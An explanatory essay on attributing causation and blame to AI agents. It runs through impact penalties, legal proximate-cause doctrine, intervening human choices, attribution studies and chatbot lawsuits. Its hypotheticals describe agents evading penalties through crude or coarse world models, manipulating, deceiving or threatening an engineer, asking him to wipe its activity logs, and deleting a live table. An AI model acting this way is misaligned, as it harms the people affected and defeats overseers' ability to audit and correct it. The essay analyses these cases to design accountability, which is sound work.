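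In 2021, Dmitri Gallow proposed a theory meant to give the same verdict in every correct model. According to McDonald, it includes the principle that a correct model stays correct when one removes an inessential variable, mainly one that is just a link in a chain. An example is the database server's receipt of the agent's command, since the command affects the table only by reaching the server. Andreas and Günther, in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, consider Gallow's theory the strongest competitor to their own. But Gallow's theory still needs defaults, as does the later one in *How to trace a causal process* (Gallow 2023). McDonald adds that Gallow's principle doesn't provide a way to recognise a model that left out an essential variable to begin with.

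McDonald's own rule, Evident Mediation, is meant to fill this gap without appealing to norms. A model may leave out a variable that lies between a possible cause and its effect if the variable fully mediates between them, meaning that the cause drops out of the effect's equation when the variable is added. If the cause stays in the equation, the variable only partially mediates, and the model must include it. SD only partially mediates between D and L, because D appears in the equation for SD and also, beside SD, in the equation for L. The model without SD is therefore unfit for judging causation, even though all its predictions are correct.

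This seems to be the best available reason for keeping SD. However, the rule requires a model to include every partially mediating event, and someone who doesn't know about the script can't know that its variable is missing. The rule also depends on the ban on logically related variables. Without that ban, "the script alone deleted the table" would qualify as a partial mediator, and the dispute over the simultaneous deletions would start again.

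Causal abstraction tests whether a simple model is faithful to a detailed one. Beckers and Halpern developed one version in 2019. The basic requirement is that intervening in the detailed model and then translating the result into coarse terms gives the same outcome as translating the intervention first and then carrying it out in the coarse model. A "storage freed" variable would fail this test if the coarse model also tracked the clinic's bookings, because deleting temporary files and deleting the bookings can each free 50 gigabytes, with very different results.

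But the model without SD passes this test, because it gives the same loss as the detailed model for every setting of D and S. It leaves out only the intervention on SD, and the verdict depends on that intervention. A coarse model can therefore predict the effects of every action it describes and still lead to a different verdict about what caused the loss.

### When the model belongs to the agent

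So far a person has chosen the variables. A learning agent may instead develop its own world model, an internal model that predicts how its environment will change, and a designer might use that model to calculate the agent's impact penalty. The agent would then escape the penalty for effects that its model fails to predict.

If the model has no variable for the clinic's bookings, no action in it can affect them, and the penalty for losing them is zero. The agent's degree of responsibility for the loss is 1 if the model includes SD, but 1/2 if it includes the schedule without SD. If the penalty were proportional to that degree, the agent would receive half the penalty because it failed to represent what the script did.

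Coarse variables can also let an agent avoid penalties. If the agent's model records only how much storage each action frees, it treats deleting the bookings the same as deleting temporary files of the same size, so both carry the same penalty. The agent doesn't have to intend this. If training adjusts the world model to increase the reward after penalties, it will tend to favour models that don't represent the damage. Training the model only to predict observations would remove that pressure, but the agent could still learn to prefer actions whose damage the model doesn't represent in detail.

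Alternatively, an auditor can supply the model. The auditor can include the bookings, the backups and SD whether or not the agent represents them, so the agent can no longer lower its penalty by keeping its own model crude. If the auditor fixes the variables before anything goes wrong, neither side can add a convenient one afterwards. But the auditor's model will have gaps too, and an agent trained against it may learn to cause harm that the model leaves out. The auditor may also work for a company with an interest in the verdict.

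The agent's own model is still useful for judging blame, which in Chockler and Halpern's sense depends on what the agent considered possible. An auditor could therefore use an independent model to decide what the agent caused, and the agent's model to find out what it foresaw. If the agent had no idea that the table held bookings, deleting the table still caused the loss, and the auditor could then ask whether the agent should have checked.

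### What capable agents have to learn

There is some theoretical reason to expect capable agents to have good causal models. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent that performs well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. If the agent always chooses optimally, the model is exact. In principle, one can reconstruct the model by observing how the agent's choices change as its environment changes.

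This offers only limited reassurance about impact penalties, because the model has to cover only variables that affect the agent's reward. If the maintenance agent's reward depends on disk space alone, and the clinic's bookings don't affect disk space, the theorem doesn't imply that the agent knows anything about the bookings. The theorem also takes the list of variables as given, and it assumes that the agent's choice affects the reward directly, as a bet does, without first changing other things that matter to the reward. That assumption limits how well the theorem applies to side effects, which mostly concern what the agent changes.

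A 2025 follow-up by Richens, Abel and colleagues, *General Agents Contain World Models*, does cover agents that change their surroundings. It shows that an agent able to achieve a broad range of many-step goals must have learned to predict how its actions change its environment. An auditor could in principle extract these predictions from the agent's behaviour. But the proof assumes that the agent can observe the whole state of its environment, and the maintenance agent may not see the clean-up schedule or the clinic's front desk.

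Both results also concern the probabilities of what follows an action, which may not determine what caused a particular outcome. Suppose the clinic loses its bookings on half the nights when the agent deletes the table and on half the nights when it doesn't. The deletion might never make any difference, or it might cause a loss on half the nights and prevent one on the other half. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so an agent could predict them perfectly without knowing whether its deletion caused the loss on any given night.

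## Legal limits on remote consequences

Even an accurate model usually contains far more causes than a court would want to hold anyone liable for. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the legal philosopher Michael Moore uses the example of the Spanish Armada. England's victory probably depended on Scottish timber, Henry VIII's obesity and the oxygen in the air over England, so all three pass the but-for test. Recent and blameworthy acts can also pass it when their connection to the harm is coincidental. In an 1859 case Moore describes, a railway carelessly delayed a train, and a flood hit the train much later and much further down the line. There would have been no damage without the delay, but delaying a train doesn't make floods any more likely.

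British and American courts apply two requirements. The conduct must be a factual cause of the harm, which courts usually decide with the but-for test or a substitute such as the NESS test. It must also be a proximate cause, meaning that the harm is closely enough related to the conduct for liability. Judges have called harms too remote, too indirect, too freakish or too hard to foresee. They often use these descriptions interchangeably, but the descriptions have different meanings, and the choice between them can decide a case.

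Some older limits were crude. For a time, a New York railway whose sparks burned down a town had to pay only for the houses the sparks lit directly, not for houses the fire then spread to. The aim was to protect a growing industry from ruinous claims. More general limits depend on directness, foresight or risk.

### Directness, foresight and risk

The broadest of them comes from the English Court of Appeal's *In re Polemis & Furness, Withy & Co* (1921). Dock workers unloading a ship carelessly knocked a plank into the hold. The plank struck a spark, which lit petrol vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship. Arbitrators found that nobody could reasonably have anticipated the spark, though a falling plank might well have done some damage. The court still held the charterers, who were responsible for the workers, liable for the whole loss of almost £200,000. It reasoned that foresight helps to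 settle whether an act was negligent, but that a negligent person is liable for all the direct consequences. Lord Justice Scrutton excluded damage from independent causes unconnected with the negligent act, and the flood that hit the delayed train seems to be a cause of this kind.

Forty years later the Privy Council, which then heard appeals from Australia, rejected this rule in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), better known as *The Wagon Mound* after the ship involved. The defendants spilled furnace oil, which fouled the slipways of a dock and later caught fire. The trial judge found that they could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. Even the dock's owners had argued that the spill must have been petrol because it had burned. The Privy Council held that the defendants were not liable in negligence for the fire, because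 the damage has to be of a kind that a reasonable person should have foreseen.

The Privy Council thought it unjust that a slight act of carelessness, with trivial foreseeable results, should make someone liable for a disaster. It also imagined two neighbours, A and C, who suffer the same unforeseeable damage, though only A suffers some foreseeable damage as well. The directness rule would compensate A for the unforeseeable damage but not C, which is hard to defend. And since the law judges whether people were careless by what they should have foreseen, the Privy Council saw no reason to judge the consequences by a different standard. Foreseeability can be stricter than directness, because a defendant who could have foreseen the intervening events is liable even for indirect damage.

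Whether damage counts as foreseeable depends heavily on how one describes its kind. Damage to the dock was foreseeable, since oil fouls slipways, but damage by fire was not. Moore raises a different objection, that the foreseeability test is mostly redundant. A harm that made an act negligent must already have been foreseeable. The test matters only when the harm that happened differs from the harm that made the act negligent, and in that case it would be better to compare the two directly.

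Section 29 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, reprinted in Reynolds and Scales (2010), limits liability to harms that result from "the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious", meaning wrongful under injury law. Suppose somebody carelessly drops a can of nitroglycerine. It doesn't explode, but it cuts a bystander's toe and he bleeds to death. Dropping the can was negligent because it might have exploded, so the death is outside the risk. According to Garmisa (2021), the Restatement also criticises the phrase "proximate causation" as a poor description of such limits.

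Moore thinks this test is good for judging culpability but misses much of what courts have used proximate cause to decide. A defendant who hits someone whose skull is unusually thin is liable if the victim dies, even though the risk of death may not be what made the blow wrongful. The test also ignores how the harm came about. In one of Moore's examples, a man lights a bomb beside a prison wall, knowing that it will kill the guard on the other side. The fuse goes out, but lightning relights it and the bomb kills the guard. The man foresaw this harm, but the standard legal answer is that he didn't cause it. Lawyers deal with such cases through a separate doctrine of superseding causes.

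### The clinic under each test

Suppose the clinic sues the firm that runs the maintenance agent, since it can't sue the agent. The firm was careless because it let the agent delete tables without checking whether anybody was using them. (In practice the contract between the firm and the clinic would probably matter more, and courts often restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. Both points can be set aside here.)

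The three tests probably give the same result for the lost bookings. The engineer restored a backup in response to the deletion, so that choice wasn't an independent cause in Scrutton's sense. Lost data is a foreseeable kind of damage, even if nobody could have predicted the mislabelled backup. And deleting a live table is careless largely because recovery might fail.

They disagree when the story changes a little:

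| Harm | Direct? | Foreseeable kind? | Within the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer restores the wrong backup and the bookings are lost | probably | yes | yes |
| The restore overloads a faulty power supply, which starts a fire | probably | no | no |
| A deletion at the wrong time of day loses the bookings | yes | yes | no |
| A tree falls on the engineer's car on the way to the office | no | no | no |

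The fire resembles the one in *Polemis*, with the faulty power supply in place of the petrol vapour. The deletion led to the fire without any independent cause, but fire isn't the kind of damage one expects from a missing table.

For the third row, suppose the firm took reasonable care over which tables the agent could delete, leaving only a small risk of a mistake. Its only carelessness was running the agent during office hours, when deletions slow the clinic's screens. The agent deletes the bookings table at noon. If it had waited until night, as it should have, somebody would have corrected its settings by then. The bad timing is therefore a but-for cause of the loss, and losing data is a foreseeable result of a deletion. But the timing was careless because it risked slowing the screens, and the clinic lost its bookings through a different risk. The carelessness and the harm are connected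 only by coincidence, as with the delayed train.

Of the three, the scope-of-risk test seems the most useful for investigating the firm, because it connects the harm to what the firm did wrong. But the result depends heavily on identifying that wrong correctly. If the firm was also careless about which tables the agent could delete, the loss is within the risk after all.

### Is the limit a fact or a policy?

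The best-known argument about liability for remote consequences is in the New York Court of Appeals' *Palsgraf v Long Is. R.R. Co* (1928). A man carrying a package jumped onto a moving train. Two guards tried to help him aboard and dislodged the package, which contained fireworks but gave no sign of it. The explosion knocked over some scales further down the platform, which injured Helen Palsgraf, who was waiting for another train. She sued the railway and lost by four votes to three.

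Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority, decided the case on duty rather than proximate cause. The guards may have been careless with the man's package, but nothing suggested a danger to someone standing as far away as Palsgraf. Cardozo wrote that "the risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed". The guards therefore hadn't wronged Palsgraf, however directly her injury followed from what they did.

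Judge William Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes a duty to the whole world not to create unreasonable dangers. Anyone injured by a careless act may therefore have a claim, so proximate cause has to limit liability. In his view, courts stop tracing the consequences of an act at some point because of convenience, public policy and a rough sense of justice. He wrote, "This is not logic. It is practical politics." His example was New York's rule on fires. If a railway negligently started a fire that spread from one building to the next, the owner of the first could recover damages but the owner of the second could not, although the railway had plainly caused both losses.

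Andrews still gave foresight some weight, but he judged it from a later point than Cardozo did. When the package falls, an injury at the other end of the platform seems extremely unlikely. Andrews started from the explosion, after which an injury 25 or 30 feet away was quite likely. The same choice of starting point arises in the clinic case, where a fire is a much less strange result of overloading a faulty power supply than of deleting a table.

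The American legal realists, scholars active from the 1920s, took Andrews's view further. Leon Green argued that "proximate cause" is only a label for a conclusion a court has reached on other grounds. Henry Edgerton suspected that even factual causation was partly policy. He pointed to the merging-fire cases, in which courts of his time often excused a careless defendant if the other fire was natural, though fires burn the same way whatever started them. *Causation in the law* (Wright 2001) groups the later sceptics by whether they want to abandon the concept of causation in favour of social goals, redefine it in terms of those goals, or keep it as useful rhetoric.

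H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in 1959 that judges were mostly applying the ordinary idea of a cause. People treat most necessary conditions, such as the oxygen in a fire, as background. They reserve the word "cause" for free, informed human acts and for abnormal events or coincidences, and they usually stop tracing an outcome back when they reach one of these. On this account, the flood breaks the causal chain between the train's delay and the damage, and a court that refuses compensation is recognizing that break rather than making policy.

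Moore also rejects the realist view, but thinks that liability should depend on what causation really is, not on what most people believe about it. He also holds that causation fades by degrees. If the purpose of injury law is to make people repair the harm they have done, a court must identify those harms before it decides who should pay. A policy verdict can't identify them, because it is already a decision about who should pay.

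This argument seems right, but how far it applies depends on the purpose of the attribution. Many legal economists think that liability exists to give people incentives, and that it should fall on whoever could have avoided the harm most cheaply. For them it doesn't much matter who caused what. An impact penalty is also meant to give incentives, so its designer can draw the line wherever it leads the agent to do the least harm, without settling whether that limit reflects a real feature of causation. An investigator who has to say what the agent did has less freedom in choosing where to draw the line.

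### A substitute for legal duty

The scope-of-risk test requires wrongful conduct, and an AI agent has no legal duties to breach. A court can still apply the test in a lawsuit because it judges the firm's conduct. But applying the test to the agent itself requires a substitute for "the risks that made the conduct wrongful".

A firm could write the reason for each of the agent's rules beside the rule. Audita's register of duties is a start, but each entry would also have to name the hazard that the duty is meant to prevent. If the rule is "never delete a table in use, because its data may be impossible to recover", the lost bookings are within the hazard and the fire is not. But harms nobody thought of would never count, and the firm would have an incentive to describe the hazards narrowly, for example as "data lost because no backup exists".

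The designer could also calculate the relevant risks. Suppose that deleting the table frees storage worth 20 points, but carries a 5 per cent chance of a data loss that does 1,000 points of harm and a one in a million chance of a fire that does 100,000. The expected harm is 50 points from the data loss and 0.1 from the fire. The risk to the data is enough to make the deletion a bad decision, and the risk of fire hardly affects it, so only the data loss would count against the agent. But suppose there are instead thirty separate hazards, each with an expected harm of 1 point. Together they make the deletion a bad decision, but none is enough to do so alone, and removing any one of them would not change the result. The designer then needs a rule for groups of risks, much as the earlier definitions needed one for groups of causes.

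The calculation may be unnecessary for a penalty on plans, because a penalty based on expected harm already gives very little weight to unlikely outcomes and so contains a version of the foreseeability test. The limits matter more for judging an agent after something has gone wrong, when even a fire that had a one-in-a-million chance of starting has already happened.

Hal Ashton (2022), in *Defining and Identifying the Legal Culpability of Side Effects Using Causal Graphs*, starts from the agent's purpose rather than from a duty. Ashton compares side effects in AI with those in medicine and argues that identifying one requires knowing what the algorithm is for and how its actions produce their effects. A causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, represents how the actions produce those effects. Ashton then grades culpability for a side effect by purpose, knowledge, recklessness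 and negligence, the categories used in the Model Penal Code, a model criminal law for American states.

In the clinic's graph, one arrow leads from the deletion to the freed storage, which is the agent's purpose, and another path leads through the engineer to the lost bookings. The loss is a side effect because the freed storage doesn't depend on it. If the agent predicted that the loss was practically certain, the relevant category is knowledge. If it predicted a substantial risk and went ahead anyway, the category is recklessness. If it should have noticed a risk but didn't, the category is negligence.

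This is more informative than treating every departure from a baseline alike, and an auditor could use it without first drawing up a list of duties. But it still requires a standard of conduct. The Model Penal Code defines recklessness and negligence by an unjustifiable risk and a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave, so somebody has to say what a reasonable maintenance agent would do. The agent's purpose may also be hard to establish, because a trained agent may not pursue exactly what its designer wanted. And the grades depend on what the agent knew or should have known, so they limit remote consequences only to the extent that foresight does.

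### AI in current law

Legislators have so far mostly left these limits alone and dealt with narrower problems. California's Assembly Bill 316 was enacted in October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The bill's author called it a simple but powerful guardrail in the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

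The firm therefore couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent deleted the table on its own initiative. But the Act expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people, so the firm could still blame whoever mislabelled the backups or argue that the loss was unforeseeable. It could presumably also argue that nobody could have foreseen how the agent would behave. That argument is quite close to the forbidden defence, and courts will have to decide how to distinguish them. The Act also doesn't make anyone liable automatically, so the clinic would still have to prove its case. The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as narrow.

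The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) updates the rules on liability for defective products, making causation easier to prove and expressly including software. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date the EU clarified in a May 2026 correction. The 1985 directive continues to govern earlier products. Member states have until 9 December to bring their own laws into line.

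Claimants must normally prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. But courts must presume the causal link in either of two situations:

- The product is defective, and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.
- Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, even after the defendant has disclosed its evidence, and the claimant shows that a causal link is likely.

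If the defect is too hard to prove, the court must presume it on the same terms. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

The directive refers to the kind of damage, as *The Wagon Mound* does, but uses it as evidence that the defect caused the harm. In *The Wagon Mound*, the Privy Council used the kind of damage to limit liability for a harm that the defendants had admittedly caused. The directive doesn't define a causal link or set a general limit on how remote the damage may be.

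The clinic would gain nothing from these presumptions, because only natural persons can claim under the directive and it excludes data used for professional purposes. But a patient who became seriously ill after missing an appointment could claim for personal injury if the agent was a defective product. The engineer's mistake wouldn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient, because the directive doesn't allow a reduction when a third party's act contributed to the damage.

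## Effects that pass through other people's choices

In the original clinic story, the deletion did no lasting harm until the engineer restored the wrong backup. Both acts are causes under the but-for test, which gives no reason to trace the harm back only as far as the engineer. But people often feel that a later human choice makes an outcome no longer attributable to whoever acted first, and Hart and Honoré tried to say when it does.

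Hart and Honoré hold that a free, deliberate and informed human act breaks the causal chain. In their example, A throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken, and the flames are about to die when B deliberately pours petrol on them. On their account, B rather than A caused the resulting forest fire. If an ordinary breeze had revived the flames instead, A would have caused it.

The exceptions mostly follow from the wording. An act isn't fully free if the person is coerced, doing a duty or trying to avert a danger. It isn't informed if the person was deceived or doesn't know an important fact. Hart and Honoré treat providing an opportunity for harm separately. Someone who leaves a house unlocked doesn't cause the burglary in the ordinary sense, because the burglar chose freely, but may still be responsible for it if they had a duty to guard against burglars.

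| What the engineer does | Does it break the chain? |
|---|---|
| Restores an old backup by mistake | no, because the act isn't informed |
| Restores an old backup on purpose, to spite the firm | yes |
| Restores an old backup that the agent has relabelled as current | no, because of the deception |
| Restores an old backup because the agent threatens to publish his private messages | no, because of the coercion |

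So the mistake in the original story doesn't end the agent's responsibility. The case would be harder if the engineer had ignored a warning that the backup was months old, because the rule doesn't clearly settle how much carelessness would end that responsibility.

Courts deal with these cases through the doctrine of superseding causes, which are later events or choices that end the earlier actor's liability. Some decisions fit Hart and Honoré's rule closely. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad* (1910), petrol escaped from a derailed tank car and a man ignited it by striking a match. The Kentucky Court of Appeals held that the railway could be liable if he had done so carelessly, but not if he had meant to start the fire.

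But a deliberate crime by someone else doesn't always end the first wrongdoer's liability. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator left a client's house unlocked while he went to buy wallpaper, and a thief got in. The decorator had to pay, because the risk of theft was what made it careless to leave the door unlocked. The Restatement (Third) takes the same approach by applying its scope-of-risk test to intervening acts in general. Modern courts can also divide damages according to fault, so they have less need to excuse the first wrongdoer altogether.

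On this approach, the mistaken restore doesn't excuse the firm either, but the spiteful restore probably does, unless the firm had reason to expect sabotage.

### Turner's comparisons

The designer of an impact penalty has to code a rule of this kind. In 2018, Turner tried to do this without considering whether anyone's choice was free or informed. He defined effects(H, M) as the set of immediate and delayed side effects that follow if the human behaves according to H and the agent according to M. He looked for a subtraction that would leave only the agent's own effects.

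If the agent makes a single choice and nobody responds to it, the naive comparison is enough:

effects(H, plan) − effects(H, nothing)

This is the usual do-nothing baseline. When people can respond to what the agent does, however, it also attributes the effects of their responses to the agent. The engineer restores a backup only because the agent deleted the table, so the bookings lost in the restore count against the agent.

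Turner's next version lets the human react in both worlds:

effects(H | plan, plan) − effects(H | plan, nothing)

"H | plan" means that the human behaves as if he had watched the agent carry out its plan. In the second world, the agent leaves the table alone, but the engineer still restores the old backup over the intact table. The clinic loses its bookings in both worlds, so that loss cancels out and the agent is penalized only for the deletion.

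This works as long as the agent's earlier actions don't change what people are able to do later. Suppose the agent pushes a vase to the left and a person then decides to break it, which was possible only because the vase had moved. In the comparison world, the person tries the same thing, but the vase isn't there. The vase breaks only in the real world, so the agent is still penalized for the person's decision.

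The final version is the step-by-step method that penalized the agent for deleting the table before the midnight script could. By the time the person breaks the vase, the push has already happened in both simulated worlds, so the vase breaks in both and the breakage cancels out. This requires that the simulated person not yet react to the step under test, or the vase would break in only one of the two worlds. The method ignores effects that don't also happen under the full plan, because otherwise an agent that knocked a vase off a table and caught it would be penalized for breaking it. The number of simulations grows with the number of steps the agent takes, but not with the number of people around it.

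Turner thought this solved clinginess but let the agent avoid the penalty for breaking a vase by getting a person to break it. A maintenance agent that wants the bookings table gone could email the engineer to say that the table is obsolete. Turner concluded that impact penalties lie on a continuum. Covering more of what other people do gives the agent more reason to control them, while covering less gives it more reason to act through them.

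### Is the trade-off as bad as it looks?

Krakovna agreed that ignoring human reactions gives the agent a reason to manipulate people, but she doubted that a penalty covering those reactions would encourage it to stop people from acting, because stopping them is itself a large effect. She thought such a penalty might simply discourage undue influence, which would be good. Turner replied that he didn't see how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without giving the agent a strong reason to offset its own actions.

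Krakovna suspected that the real conflict was between offsetting and manipulation. The step-by-step baseline avoids offsetting but allows manipulation, while the baseline of doing nothing from the start does the reverse. Some combination of the two might avoid both problems. She also wanted to extend Turner's treatment of humans to anything else that reacts to the agent. This seems right for the clinic, where backup software could have done the restoring, but it would also let the agent act through software.

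Turner saw a further problem with a baseline in which the AI does nothing from the start, because people react to inaction too. If an AI system did nothing after its launch, its owners would probably conclude that the design had failed and try another. The baseline would then include the effects of a different AI.

Daniel Filan, another alignment researcher, collected test cases for impact penalties, including one for each side of Turner's trade-off. In the first, a supervisor gives an agent a new task every day. One evening the agent works out that the next day's task will probably be drastic, such as starting an ice age. It could wait or manipulate the supervisor into asking it to set the table for lunch instead. In the second, the agent would do best at its task by unleashing nanobots that eat the world, but making a sandwich is nearly as good. A penalty that ignores human acts might lead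 the agent to talk people into building the nanobots.

According to Filan, all the published methods he knew of would make the sandwich. Most would also let a person in the next room eat sushi in peace, so they avoided both manipulation and clinginess in simple cases. He thought all the methods failed the supervisor test in their default form. But when a reader suggested that step-by-step baselines might pass it, Filan first disagreed and then withdrew his objection, so his claim that all the methods fail is in doubt.

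It also isn't always clear what the agent should do. In a case from Armstrong and Levinstein, an AI cook makes breakfast for Charlie, whose vote will decide an election. If the cook serves apricots, Charlie will vote for Alice, as he would have without the AI. If it serves biscuits, which he prefers, he will vote for Bob. Armstrong and Levinstein think the cook should be free to make biscuits, because many small things could swing such a close election. Filan is less sure, because an agent allowed to tip every close decision it encounters could have a lot of influence over the world, even if each person chooses freely.

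### The vase at gunpoint

Turner ended by asking how a designer could distinguish an agent that forces someone at gunpoint to break a vase from one that does something else, after which a person decides to break a vase. He wanted a method that didn't depend on value judgments about influence. Any such rule has to answer his question.

In the simplest structural model, A is 1 if the agent acts, B is 1 if the person hits the vase, and V is 1 if the vase breaks. The equations are B = A and V = B in both cases, so a definition that uses only the equations must treat the gunman like the agent that pushed the vase within reach. Turner had a hunch that a solution might involve something like the Shapley value. But if the breakage needs both the agent's act and the person's choice, the Shapley value assigns half of the breakage to each in both cases.

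A richer model can distinguish the two cases by also representing what will happen to the person if they refuse. The designer could then hold the agent responsible for a person's act whenever the agent has left that person with worse alternatives, by their own preferences, than if it had done nothing. The gunman has done this but the agent that pushed the vase has not, so the designer can separate the cases without judging whether threatening people is wrong.

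However, the rule gives the wrong answer in other cases. An agent that warns the engineer it will report him if he restores an unchecked backup makes one of his options worse, but the warning is proper. Now suppose the table is already gone, and the agent offers to restore the right backup if the engineer first wipes the agent's activity logs. This improves the engineer's options compared with the agent doing nothing. But if restoring backups is the agent's job, the engineer is facing a threat. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1969 that the difference between a threat and an offer depends on the normal or morally expected course of events, so telling them apart again requires a value judgment.

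Another possible rule would hold the agent responsible for any choice it could predict with near certainty. People at gunpoint are predictable, but so are people who leave a building when they hear a genuine fire alarm. A capable agent might also predict many ordinary choices, so the better it became at forecasting, the more of other people's behaviour would count as its own doing.

Deception needs a different rule from coercion, because the person at gunpoint knows what is going on. One possible test is whether the deceived person would have made the same choice if they had known what the agent knew. This test covers the relabelled backup, but not an agent that wears someone down with flattery or nagging.

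Value-free rules can separate Turner's two cases, but none of these three separates acceptable from unacceptable influence in general. Turner became more pessimistic about finding a concise solution that avoids difficult judgments of this kind. The rule about worse alternatives might still be good enough for a penalty. It would not address deception, and it would make the agent too reluctant to give legitimate warnings, though that reluctance seems a smaller problem than an agent that threatens people.

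### Making an innocent agent a cause

If a rule attributes people's responses to the agent, people can exploit it by choosing how to respond. Suppose an engineer with a grudge decides to delete the clinic's bookings on any night when the agent clears its temporary files, and only then. The agent clears the files, as it should, and the engineer deletes the bookings. The clinic would have kept its bookings if the agent had not performed this harmless act, so the act passes the but-for test and the agent's degree of responsibility is 1.

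Du and Chen built an attack of this kind to test Audita, their system for tracing accidents among AI agents. The attacker sends a harmful command only if a message from the victim is present, and cites that message as the reason. The citation gives the victim's message a path to the harm, so the message passes the production gate. In a second attack, the attacker arranges a harm that was going to happen anyway so that only the victim could have prevented it. Both attacks succeeded in all 600 simulated incidents, raising the victim's degree of responsibility to 1.

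Better record-keeping can't prevent this, because every message is genuine and the victim really is a cause. Du and Chen therefore separate involvement from culpability, and Audita finds an agent culpable only if it also broke a duty. Whether it did must be computable from the agent's own messages and the inputs it acted on, so another party's accusation isn't enough. Du and Chen prove that an agent that keeps its duties can never be found culpable, and Audita found the victim culpable in none of the 600 incidents.

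Hart and Honoré would instead clear the agent by denying that it caused the loss, because the engineer's act was free, deliberate and informed. For an investigation, it seems better to keep the causal verdict and judge fault separately, since the firm may want to know what prompted the engineer's act. This also offers a practical answer to Turner's question. The firm can register duties not to threaten or deceive people, which records the value judgment where others can criticize it.

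Culpability verdicts therefore depend heavily on the register. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts fixed and changed only the standard of duty, 69.8 per cent of the verdicts flipped. They also prove that if agents can make honest mistakes, no standard of this kind can both clear everyone who kept to their duties and catch every wrong output that caused harm.

The protection also seems to cover only agents that did nothing wrong. Suppose the maintenance agent has a duty to file a report by midnight and files it a minute late. If the engineer makes the late report his trigger for deleting the bookings, the breach is a but-for cause of the loss, and Audita's rules appear to make the agent culpable. The scope-of-risk test would exclude the loss, because the deadline isn't meant to prevent sabotage.

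An agent in training can be extorted if its penalty covers everything people do in response to its actions. For example, anyone could stop it from clearing temporary files by credibly threatening to do damage if it does. Excluding free, deliberate and informed acts from the penalty would make such threats ineffective, but the agent could then persuade a willing person to do damage and avoid the penalty. The penalty would still have to cover acts that the agent had asked for or encouraged.

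### How people judge a chain with an AI in it

Hart and Honoré thought their rule described how ordinary people reason. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested how people in Britain and America judge causal chains that include an AI system. Participants read a story in which someone's bank accounts are hacked after a user talks with an AI. They then rated each party from 0 to 100 on causality, blame and how well it could have foreseen the outcome, and estimated how likely the outcome would have been without that party.

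In the first study, 50 people read about a user who asks an AI to "generate money quickly", after which the AI decides by itself to hack a bank. They gave the AI an average causal rating of 80 and the user 42. Later studies, with about 160 people each, varied who chose the illegal means and swapped the roles of human and AI. The rounded causal ratings were as follows:

| Story | Whoever gave the instruction | Whoever did the hacking |
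|---|---|---|
| User tells the AI to hack the bank | 82 | 62 |
| User asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 51 | 80 |
| AI tells a person to hack the bank | 56 | 84 |
| AI asks for money, person chooses to hack | 27 | 93 |

When one party ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, participants rated the human as more of a cause, whether the human gave the order or followed it. When the hacker chose the illegal means, participants rated the hacker as more of a cause, whether it was human or AI. The AI's rating did not change significantly when it also chose the goal, out of a desire for influence.

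The last two rows are closest to the clinic case, because the AI acts first and a person follows. A person who hacks a bank on an AI's instructions seems to act freely, deliberately and knowingly, but participants still gave the AI 56 points. People apparently discount the earlier actor rather than ignore it. The 27 points in the last row may not be purely a discount for the person's choice, because participants also thought the AI made less difference than the person. They put the likelihood of the hack at about 46 out of 100 without the AI and about 22 without the person.

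The ratings depended on how the story described the AI. When Carro and Lagnado split it into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out, the causal rating of the user who had only asked for money fell from 51 to 25. They also report that the AI's rating fell from 80 to 69, but 69 is the rating of the language model alone, and the tool was rated 78. Adding a developer who had skipped safety tests also lowered the user's rating significantly but left the AI's largely unchanged. A defendant in a real case could therefore gain by describing the system as several parts.

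All the studies used the same bank story. They show that people distinguish between following an instruction and choosing the means, but they don't test the exceptions to Hart and Honoré's rule, because none included a threat, a deception or an honest mistake like the engineer's.

### The chatbot suits

Courts now face these questions in lawsuits over deaths that followed conversations with chatbots. The last act in the causal chain is usually the user's. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause. They have made exceptions where the defendant's wrong left the person unable to control the impulse, or where the defendant had a duty to prevent the suicide, as a hospital may have.

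In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her teenage son, Sewell Setzer. According to the complaint, he took his life moments after telling a Character.AI chatbot that he would "come home right now" (Brittain, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide*, 2025). The complaint calls his death the predictable result of months of manipulation by the app's characters, according to the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents her. In Hart and Honoré's terms, this amounts to denying that his act was free and informed.

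On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed, including the one for wrongful death, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). On negligence, she wrote that releasing the app had "created a foreseeable risk of harm" that the defendants were in a position to control. The legal scholar Eric Goldman quotes this passage in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* and calls the ruling extremely dangerous for the AI industry. He expects the defendants to contest the point once there is evidence. At this stage a judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true, so the ruling leaves open whether the chatbot caused the death and whether the suicide superseded the company's conduct.

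The failure-to-warn claim depends on a different person's choice, the mother's. She alleges that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers. To pass the but-for test, she must persuade a court that she would have done so.

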